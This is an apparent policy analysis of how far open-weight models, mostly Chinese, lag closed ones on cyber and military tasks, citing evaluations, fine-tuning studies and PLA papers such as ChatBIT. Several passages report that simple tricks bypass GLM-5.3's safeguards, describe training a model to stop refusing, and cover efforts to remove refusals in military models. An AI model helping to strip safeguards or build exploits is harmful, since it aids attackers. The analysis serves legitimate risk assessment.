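On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. On the range, it kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, and on average got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks and did much worse on the range. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

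AISI trusts the range result less because it has fewer ranges than tasks, and it could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The distinction matters for an army because officers who direct an operation step by step can do the planning themselves and use the model for individual skills, where the lag is shorter. Cost may also matter. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could afford about seventy tries with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

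Another measure uses the time a human expert would need for a task. *Import AI 452*, an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter, summarises a study in which ten security professionals helped estimate these times. The best models succeeded half the time on tasks that would take an expert about 3.2 hours. GLM-5, an earlier Zhipu model, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier on this measure.

In October, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and found a longer lag than AISI had found for narrow tasks. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, report that GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Their index combines about fifteen benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that most of these measure the ability to build exploits, which are working code that takes advantage of a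 flaw. Closed models made an unusually large jump in that skill in April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI had warned that its estimate of a four to seven month lag did not show whether open models would repeat the jump.

| What the test measured | Open model | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, Progress Index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release |
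| General, Progress Index (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days at release |
| General (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| General, average since January 2026 (Edwards and Emberson) | Best open models | Various | 4 months |
| Furniture photographs (Epoch AI) | Best open models | Various | 7 months |
| Cyber (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber, narrow tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
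| Cyber, simulated network (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Cyber, mostly exploits (Lee and Barry) | GLM-5.3 | Various | 6–7 months |

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the model could turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and join those blocks into a complete chain. Anthropic gave it to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

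Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic published tests of the model on September 29. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it too could build complete exploits without human help. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. In November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited a September finding by an American developer, evidently Anthropic, that Zhipu's model built exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. They concluded that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity.

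Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a commercial interest in warnings about open weights, but other testers also found the model strong. In a September 17 assessment, CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). No openly available model had done better in Irregular's tests.

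Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, ran a test closer to a real operation. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases and produced exploits that needed a single click from the victim, at about $1,000 each.

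The gap between the model and Mythos Preview is less certain. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far a model gets towards a full exploit. The available scores come from different testers.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.4% | Zhipu |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | CAISI |
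| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Zhipu |
| Leading American models, average | Closed | 76.2% | CAISI and AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Zhipu's comparison |

KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* gives Zhipu's figures for its two models, and CAISI gives the figure for Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American average, and eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the score of Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview. The rows are not strictly comparable. According to Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company ran three revisions and credited each task with everything the model achieved in any of them, which gives a higher result than averaging the three.

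GLM-5.3 appears to have caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but it is well behind at exploiting them. On the CyberGym benchmark for finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. In a six-hour test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Zhipu acknowledges that its model is better at the earlier stages of the work than at complete operations.

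Epoch's lag of six to seven months does not quite fit the chairmen's conclusion, which came a month later. Six to seven months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April, around when Mythos Preview appeared. But Zhipu had planned to publish the weights at the end of August, and six to seven months before that is January or February, before Mythos Preview. The chairmen's conclusion is better supported if it means that an open model can now do the kind of thing that made Anthropic hold a model back. GLM-5.3 can, though less reliably than the best closed models. A constant lag of six months gives no protection against a capability that closed models acquired seven months ago.

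All four rival militaries can download GLM-5.3, so an American open model adds to their cyber operations only if it is better than GLM-5.3 at that work. If CAISI's ranking is right, no American open model was better in mid-September. The ranking does not cover Beam and Ergo, which came out later.

### From Llama to Kimi

Chinese developers got this far partly by building on American releases. In November 2023 the Beijing company 01.AI published Yi-34B, which used the architecture of Meta's Llama with newly trained weights. DeepSeek's first large language model, released the same month, largely followed Llama's design, and Alibaba adapted Llama's training approach for the first Qwen. Some later models started from Llama's weights. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also published smaller models made by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen on R1's outputs.

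This was a clear case of indirect uplift, but the amount is hard to judge. Llama's architecture combined ideas that other researchers had already published, so a capable lab could have developed something similar without it. Llama probably saved these companies months of trial and error rather than years. The finished weights were more useful to groups that could not have trained a model of that size.

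By 2026 American companies were building on Chinese models. The House chairmen investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the programming tool Cursor, and concluded that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy. They attributed this to low cost, easy customisation and performance near the frontier, and found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.

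The reversal weakens the case that American open weights still help Chinese laboratories. Moonshot's engineers can learn less from a model three months behind their own than 01.AI's engineers could learn from Llama. They may still learn something, since a model that is weaker overall can use a better method for one part of the work, and published recipes like those for Beam make such methods easier to copy. Recent progress has come partly from the later stages of training that these recipes describe. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench with the same base model, after Zhipu expanded its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. But Zhipu did this two months before Reflection published anything.

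The chairmen see distillation as the important channel now. They found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models through networks of fraudulent accounts, and that American firms also help supply training data. If they are right, most of the indirect uplift comes from closed models, and a ban on publishing weights would not stop it. But distillation does not seem to be the whole explanation, because GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on private break-in scenarios, which a pure copy would have had trouble doing.

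### Whether Chinese weights will stay public

All of these comparisons assume that Chinese companies will keep releasing open models. Chinese policy still favours this. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and the House chairmen regard open release as a strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

Zhipu has also shown signs of caution. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, and gave a group of launch partners access first. An AI governance researcher in Beijing told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The delay is a short version of Commey's defender-first window. Two weeks make no difference to a foreign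 army, but now that Zhipu has delayed one release, it could delay the next for six months.

Some new Chinese licences are also stricter, requiring large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, but this would not affect a military that ignores licences. More seriously, the House chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

Beijing could stop a particular release while still supporting open models in general. For example, it could require an export licence for advanced models but exempt technology that is already public. Kimi K3.1 Pro would then be exempt, but officials could refuse a licence for an unpublished successor.

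If Chinese companies stopped publishing open models, the PLA would hardly be affected, because it can get models from them directly. Russia, Iran and North Korea would keep the models they had already downloaded, but even the newest Chinese substitute for an American model would gradually become outdated. If Chinese companies had published nothing after December 3, and American open models stayed 175 days behind the closed frontier, as Ergo was at its release, an American open model would match Kimi K3.1 Pro around February 23, 2027. After that, each better American release would give Iran and North Korea a model better than any they could get from China, unless Beijing shared its closed models with them.

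### Test scores and military usefulness

None of the general indices was designed to measure military work. Their questions come from areas like programming, science and office tasks. AISI warns against drawing conclusions from its cyber results about any other capability, and even those results come from easier conditions than a real attack. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, while an intelligence service cares a great deal about staying unnoticed.

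Models with similar lags can also differ greatly in usefulness. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the frontier at release, and Kimi K3 was 95. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming jobs for which customers pay Anthropic. Closed models had become good enough for such work in the meantime, and open models followed. Military tasks may have similar capability thresholds, but the indices do not show where they are.

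Booz Allen, a defence contractor that sells cyber services to the US government, argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing a model alone understates the danger, because attackers combine it with software tools and a program that lets it act by itself. An attack on several large South Korean banks in autumn 2026 fits this view. According to public reports that the House chairmen cite, the attacker combined a DeepSeek model with an open-source break-in tool developed in China. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weaker of the two Chinese models on AISI's range, so a middling model with a good tool may be enough against a real target.

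A direct test of what Ergo adds for a PLA signals unit would run Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro on the chips the unit has, with the same intercepts and tools, and then ask the unit's analysts which summaries they could use. The 14-point gap between the two models on the Progress Index is a poor guide to the result.

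## Experiments that adapt open models to military or dangerous tasks

Benchmark scores usually measure a model as its developer released it, but an army with the weights can fine-tune the model for its own work. An estimate of uplift should therefore compare models after fine-tuning. OpenAI came close to doing this in 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

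In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise, its own data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained one version of the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and gave other versions further training in biology or hacking, using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods. OpenAI kept these versions private.

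For biology, the study compared the resulting model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. All three open models were Chinese, so the study also compared an American release with the Chinese substitutes available at the time.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as Kimi K2 on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge and slightly higher than DeepSeek at spotting errors in laboratory protocols. On long written answers about biological threats, it was within the margin of error of all three Chinese models. It clearly beat them only at troubleshooting unpublished protocols, where gpt-oss had been ahead even before fine-tuning. On four further tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it averaged three to five points more than DeepSeek with web browsing and about the same as o3. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might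 add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do.

The team did not give the Chinese models the same fine-tuning because it lacked the capacity to repeat the work on each of them. The measured lead is therefore an upper limit on the uplift, as long as fine-tuning would not have made the Chinese models worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 60 and DeepSeek scores 56 as released. If the same training would have lifted DeepSeek to 59, releasing gpt-oss adds one point instead of four. The lead of three to five points on SecureBio's tests is therefore probably an overestimate of the uplift for the attacker in the study.

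The cyber half of the study compares gpt-oss only with o3, not with rival open models. The team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The training raised its score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error and left it below o3. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. These results show that gpt-oss was weak at hacking in 2025, but they would not have helped a PLA cyber unit choose between it and Kimi K2.

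OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. State weapons programmes don't employ novices, so whether a model reaches this threshold doesn't determine whether it would help them.

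METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR also criticised OpenAI for not publishing the criteria for "High". OpenAI did not ask METR whether an attacker with more resources than the study assumed could get more capability from the model. The PLA has far more resources, but it can also turn to Chinese laboratories that train models from scratch.

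### How the comparison has dated

In 2026 British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, a successor to Kimi K2, on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, according to TechInformed, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers judged that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems once somebody had directed it and given it initial access. In OpenAI's own tests in 2025, its o3 model could not finish even the easy networks without hints, but those networks were different, so the scores are not directly comparable.

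Open models have also improved at biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, which placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks. gpt-oss-120b may have added something in August 2025, but it probably adds very little now for an army that can run GLM-5.2.

The finding that extra hacking practice hardly helped may also be out of date. If gpt-oss failed mainly because it was bad at long tasks, the same practice could help a newer model that handles them well. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* advises developers to retest after any material change in a model's training, architecture or tools. The 2025 result is therefore no evidence that Amazon's Ergo or Reflection's Beam is equally harmless after fine-tuning.

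### A military version of gpt-oss-20b

The American company EdgeRunner AI makes language models that soldiers can run offline on their own laptops. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. Other language models had turned the documents into questions and answers. The company then compared its model with GPT-5, at the time one of the best closed models, on four private test sets. It ran both models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which sets how much a model works through a question before answering.

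| Test set | Questions | EdgeRunner 20B's errors compared with GPT-5's, both at medium effort | Result for EdgeRunner 20B at low, medium and high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (mostly infantry) | 180 | 27% fewer | Tie, tie, win |
| Combat medic | 446 | 32% more | Tie, tie, loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 39% more | Tie, tie, tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer | Loss, win, win |

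The small model won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven. The ties are weaker evidence of parity than they look. On the cyber set, 39 percent more errors still counted as a tie because 142 questions are too few to rule out chance. On the 5,000-question set, a 5 percent difference was enough for a win.

The questions mostly have short answers in published doctrine. One asks how artillery units return fire when the enemy is jamming them, and the reference answer lists four measures. Army officers checked the questions in three of the sets, which were generated by a process similar to the one used for the training data. Only the cyber set came entirely from a human expert. The results therefore show that a model small enough for a laptop can learn a large body of doctrine, which would be useful to an army with few chips. Untuned gpt-oss-20b produced about 23 tokens, or word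 fragments, a second on a MacBook Air, fast enough for a soldier to read along.

EdgeRunner did not publish a score for untuned gpt-oss-20b on these sets, so the paper does not show how much the fine-tuning helped. The company also did not fine-tune a Chinese model for comparison.

A later paper, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), tested models on 221 questions by US Army veterans, who chose ones that were realistic and that a model might treat as unsafe. EdgeRunner 20B, which had roughly matched GPT-5 on doctrine, answered 3 percent of them, the same share as untuned gpt-oss-20b. Among Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 answered 67 percent, Qwen 3 32B 29 percent and MiniMax M2 9 percent. Meta's Llama 4 Scout answered 54 percent.

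A military unit using the models as released would have got more answers from DeepSeek R1 than from any American open model in the test. But an army can cheaply remove built-in safeguards, as Özcan and colleagues note, so refusal rates are a poor measure of how much a model adds to its capabilities.

### Fine-tuning a Chinese model on American doctrine

Researchers at Korea University and the South Korean defence company Hanwha Systems started from a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base (Park, In and colleagues, 2026, *SALUTE*). They trained it further on American doctrine, then on 255,000 military questions and answers, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers. Their test has 2,638 open-ended and 973 multiple-choice questions about doctrine and defence news.

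| Model | Developer's country | Open-ended score (0–100) | Multiple choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | United States | 49.5 | 70.2% |
| Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct | United States | 56.5 | 71.6% |
| Tulu-3-8B | United States | 60.8 | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | China | 56.0 | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | China | 55.2 | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after military training | China | 64.5 | 86.0% |
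| Qwen3-30B | China | 62.8 | 78.1% |
| GPT-5 | United States | 72.3 | 92.2% |

After the training, the 8-billion-parameter model beat a Qwen model nearly four times its size, but not GPT-5. A Chinese base model (the model that fine-tuning starts from) is evidently good enough to learn American doctrine. An army without access to American weights could fine-tune one on its own manuals.

It is unclear whether a military would lose anything by starting from Qwen instead of an American model. Before military training, the American model Tulu did best among models of this size on open-ended questions, but the Qwen models did better on multiple choice. The same training might have lifted Llama or Granite past Qwen, or left them behind. Park and colleagues list other base models as future work. Their test may also slightly favour particular models, since Qwen3-30B wrote the multiple-choice options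 and gpt-oss-120b graded the open-ended answers.

An older US Army project shows why it is hard to separate the effect of the base model from that of fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes three generations of a model called TRACLM. The average score rose from 36 to 52 to 69 percent, but each new generation had both a different base model and better training data. The first started from the American RedPajama, the second from Llama 2, and the third from a model by the French company Mistral AI.

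Some of the gain from fine-tuning was also short-lived. On 577 questions from Army officers' courses, the third TRACLM got 69.9 percent right, while Meta's newer Llama 3 8B got 72.9 percent with no Army training. TRACLM still averaged higher across all seven tests, 69 to 63. For an army that expects a better base model every few months, having the data and staff to repeat the fine-tuning may matter more than today's fine-tuned model.

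### From doctrine questions to open-ended planning

Good open models from the United States and China already score close to the maximum on many factual military questions. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of military rules such as when soldiers may open fire and how they must treat detainees, DeepSeek V3 got 94.8 percent right, Llama 4 got 94.3 percent, and the best closed models got 95.4 percent. An American model can therefore add very little on a test like this, with or without fine-tuning.

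Planning leaves more room for models to differ. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 battlefield situations from conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked for a course of action. Three language models used a fixed scoring guide to grade the plans on choice of targets, use of resources, timing and preservation of forces. The table gives each model's average score over all situations, weighted by the number of situations in each type of terrain, and its score for the 71 situations in which one side was more than three times as strong as the other.

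| Model | Type | All situations | Very unequal forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | American, closed | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Chinese, open | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Chinese, open | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | American, open | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Phi-3 Mini | American, open, small | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Chinese, open, small | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | American, open, small | 0.17 | 0.09 |

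Llama 4 Maverick scored lower than both large Chinese models in every type of situation, so an army that already had DeepSeek-V3.2 would have gained nothing by switching to Maverick for this task. A model's size affected its score much more than its country of origin. The small models, which ran on a gaming laptop, failed at nearly everything beyond the simplest situations. Compressing them to save memory made them even worse, with Phi-3 Mini's score falling from 0.22 to 0.12.

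Together with EdgeRunner's results, this suggests that a small fine-tuned model can match a far larger one on doctrine questions, and perhaps on drafting routine reports, but fail at open-ended planning. A doctrine question can be answered from one passage in a manual, but a planner has to weigh terrain, civilians, supplies and the enemy's likely response against each other. But the evidence on planning comes from untuned models with three or four billion parameters. Li and colleagues did not test EdgeRunner 20B or any other model with military training, so a larger, fine-tuned laptop model might do better. Two of the three graders, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models graded.

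### An experiment that would measure uplift

EdgeRunner's high scores show that a fine-tuned American model is useful for some military work. To show uplift, somebody would have to give a Chinese model the same fine-tuning and find that it did worse. Let $A$ be the best score that an army can reach on a task by fine-tuning an American open model, and $C$ the best it can reach with a Chinese one. The army will use whichever is better, so the American release adds

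$$U=\max(A,C)-C.$$

Suppose that fine-tuning raises an American model's score from 60 to 80 and a Chinese model's from 62 to 79. A paper about the American model alone would report a gain of 20 points, but for a rival that could use either model, the uplift from the American one is one point. If the Chinese model reached 83 instead, the uplift would be zero.

The experiment needs at least three base models, and preferably two from each country in each size class. In December 2026 the large class could include Ergo, Beam, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. The small class could include gpt-oss-20b and Qwen models that fit on the same laptop. *Research on intelligent generation of structural demolition suggestions based on multi-model collaboration* (2025) applied this basic design to a civilian task, advice on demolishing buildings, by fine-tuning Qwen, Llama, Mistral and ChatGLM models with the same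 settings.

Every base model should get the same training documents, in the language of the army in question. The military training data described above are almost entirely American and in English, so tests that use them may give a wrong estimate of how well each model would learn Chinese or Persian manuals. Each model should also get the same amount of computing, including for trial runs. EdgeRunner made more than 40 full fine-tuning runs to develop its model. If one base model gets 40 attempts and another gets one, the result partly measures the engineers' effort. Repeating the final run several times for each model would show how much of the difference between models is due to chance.

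The tasks should include answering doctrine questions, drafting reports from messy source material, and writing open-ended plans. Serving or retired officers should write the test material by hand and grade the answers without knowing which model produced them. Each answer needs at least two graders, because experienced officers can disagree about a plan. A second stage could compare the work of staff officers using each model with that of a control group using none. A model that writes slightly better plans than another may be no more useful if officers have to correct both models' plans.

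The tests must also have enough questions to detect a difference between models. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and one model is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions. Experimenters would then need about 620 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of five percentage points at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 142 questions, the size of EdgeRunner's cyber set, they could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more.

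Before seeing any scores, both sides should agree on the smallest difference that would matter to an army, say five points. Advocates of restriction would have good evidence if the best fine-tuned American model beat the best Chinese one by clearly more than that, especially on planning. They would also have a case if the American model did equally well on much weaker hardware, because an isolated North Korean unit might then run it but not the Chinese model.

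Opponents would have good evidence if the Chinese model scored higher, or if the whole margin of error lay below a five-point American lead. Failing to find a significant difference would not be enough, because a small test can miss a large difference.

The experimenters could then repeat the comparison using only Chinese models that were at least six months old. This would estimate how much American releases would help Russia, Iran and North Korea if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights for six months. The small-model half of the experiment would be fairly cheap. Ruiz and Sell trained the third TRACLM in 26 hours on a workstation with four graphics processors. Fine-tuning Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost far more, but an American lead in planning would be most likely to matter among the largest models.

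## What Chinese military research papers show

Nobody has published that experiment. But Chinese military researchers have been choosing between American and Chinese models since 2023, and some say in their papers which model they chose. The best-known of these papers describes ChatBIT, the military chatbot based on Meta's Llama.

### ChatBIT

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, June 2024) presented ChatBIT in a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Two of the six authors worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research body. Three came from the Beijing Institute of Technology and one from Minzu University. The team acknowledged a grant from Beijing's municipal science foundation.

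The team wanted a model for open-source intelligence, intelligence drawn from public material such as news reports and websites. They wrote that existing chatbots invented facts too often for this work. To make their own model, ChatBIT, they collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune a model they call LLaMA-13B. ChatBIT did better on all four measures than Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that American university researchers had also made from Llama.

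| Measure | What it counts | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Short word sequences in the answer that also occur in a reference answer | 2.39 |
| ROUGE-1 | Single words shared with the reference | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of words shared with the reference | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest run of words in the same order, with gaps allowed | 1.59 |

These are small leads on scales that usually run to 100. The measures also reward wording similar to the reference answers, so an answer that gets one crucial name wrong can still score well. Fine-tuning teaches a model the style of its training dialogues, which raises its scores if the reference answers have the same style.

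*PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, describes two examples from the ChatBIT paper. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. An analyst could find the correct answer on the laboratory's website. When asked how a weapon's contribution to combat power relates to combat effectiveness, ChatBIT gave a detailed analysis and Vicuna a superficial one.

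ChatBIT's developers hoped to extend it from intelligence analysis to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Pomfret and Pang found no statement that the PLA had put the model into service, and they could not confirm its capabilities.

Meta called the PLA's use unauthorized and questioned whether the researchers had achieved much. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at the company, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens in most models' training data. The comparison is a little unfair, because those trillions are used to train a base model, not to fine-tune it. The South Korean team that fine-tuned Qwen on American doctrine got clear gains from 255,000 questions and answers. Pentagon spokesman John Supple said only that open-source models had benefits and drawbacks and that the department would keep monitoring competitors'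 capabilities.

### The 90 percent figure and the version of Llama

ChatBIT's published comparison is with Vicuna, so it doesn't show how close ChatBIT came to GPT-4. ChatBIT is sometimes credited with 90 percent of GPT-4's performance, but Pomfret and Pang wrote that it had outperformed other models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4. Cheung attaches the figure to Vicuna. That is also wrong, because Vicuna's developers claimed in March 2023 that their model reached 90 percent of the quality of ChatGPT, which then ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. They used GPT-4 as the judge.

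Press accounts also disagree about which Llama the team used, but it was almost certainly the first, because Zhang and colleagues wrote "LLaMA-13B", without a 2. Pomfret and Pang named Llama 2 13B and dated its release to February 2023, while a version of their story in The Japan Times says "an earlier Llama 2 13B". Cheung also calls the base model Llama 2, but describes a model that Meta introduced in early 2023 and trained on one trillion tokens, which fits the first Llama. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and trained it on two trillion tokens.

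The version matters because Meta never published the first Llama openly. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for noncommercial use, and somebody leaked them within about a week. In the most cited case of the PLA using an American open-weight model, the PLA therefore probably used a leaked one. A ban on open publication would not have covered Meta's release, although stricter security might have prevented the leak.

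### What ChatBIT would have lacked without Llama

Comparing ChatBIT with Vicuna cannot show what Llama contributed, because both models started from Llama and the difference between them comes from the fine-tuning. Estimating Llama's contribution would require a version of ChatBIT built on a Chinese base model, and nobody has published one.

*Aiwu Large Model+* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a virtual staff officer that takes spoken orders and drafts plans. The paper comes from a laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the same high command as the People's Liberation Army. To choose a base model, the researchers ran LLaMA-7B and two six-billion-parameter versions of the Chinese model GLM on two graphics cards with no internet connection. They also tried larger Chinese models online.

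| Model | Where it ran | Extracting names and places from orders | Drafting a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (American) | Locally | Usable | Useful as a reference, but weak in Chinese |
| GLM-6B (Chinese) | Locally | Usable | Useful as a reference |
| GLM3-6B (Chinese) | Locally | Usable | Useful as a reference |
| GLM-4 (Chinese) | Online | Usable | Useful as a reference |

The laboratory chose GLM-6B and later moved to GLM3-6B. In a demonstration, an officer told the system about an earthquake, and the system looked up nearby rescue forces, proposed a route and wrote a march plan. The language model picked out the places and units and called smaller programs that used a separate database to find the forces and plan the route.

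The comparison is rough, since Cui and colleagues rated the models in words instead of scores. They also wanted a Chinese model for political reasons and counted Llama's American origin against it. But they had no obvious reason to invent Llama's weakness in Chinese. Six of the seven data sources for the first Llama were in English, and the seventh was Wikipedia in 20 languages with Latin or Cyrillic scripts. ChatBIT and Vicuna therefore both started from a base model trained on very little Chinese. If the test questions were in Chinese, as they probably were, Vicuna was easy to beat.

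With 13 billion parameters, Llama was twice the size of GLM-6B, which Cui and colleagues found forgetful and easily misled. Llama's English training data may also have helped with questions about American forces. But these advantages did not last long. GLM-6B came out in March 2023, a month after Llama. Baichuan, a Beijing company, published a Chinese model with 13 billion parameters in July, and Alibaba published Qwen-14B in September. Zhang and colleagues could have started with Baichuan's model and still published in June 2024.

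Llama probably saved the team at most five months, and perhaps no time if they began work after July 2023. Baichuan, like some other Chinese models, borrowed part of its design from Llama, so a team using Baichuan would still have benefited indirectly from Llama. GLM owed less to Llama, since its developers had described a 130-billion-parameter version in August 2022, half a year before Meta announced Llama.

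Cheung found other military papers that used Llama 2. In one, two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state aircraft manufacturer, had the model choose settings for jamming an enemy radar in simulated air combat. A second program, which had learned by trial and error, reacted to the enemy's moves. Adding the language model raised the second program's reward score by about 25 to 31 percent, but a Chinese language model might have raised it as much. The simulated radar also behaved as its programmers expected, and a real American radar may not.

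Researchers at an institute of the arms manufacturer NORINCO proposed using Llama 2 70B to control troops in computer simulations, so that they would react to terrain and threats instead of following a script. For a few months after Llama 2's release in July 2023, no Chinese company offered open weights of that size, so the model may have been a real help to anyone who started then. Alibaba published a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters in November 2023, and the NORINCO researchers presented their paper in August 2024.

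### Small models trained on closed American ones

At the end of July 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Sunny Cheung had analysed more than 60 of the papers, and Reuters checked them and added about two dozen military cases. The review found that researchers linked to the PLA widely used distillation, in some cases with closed OpenAI and Anthropic models as teachers. Cheung had published his own account, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026), a day earlier.

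Distillation doesn't always involve an American model. An engineer can also use it to shrink his own model to fit on a drone, so each case in the review has to be checked individually.

#### Code summaries

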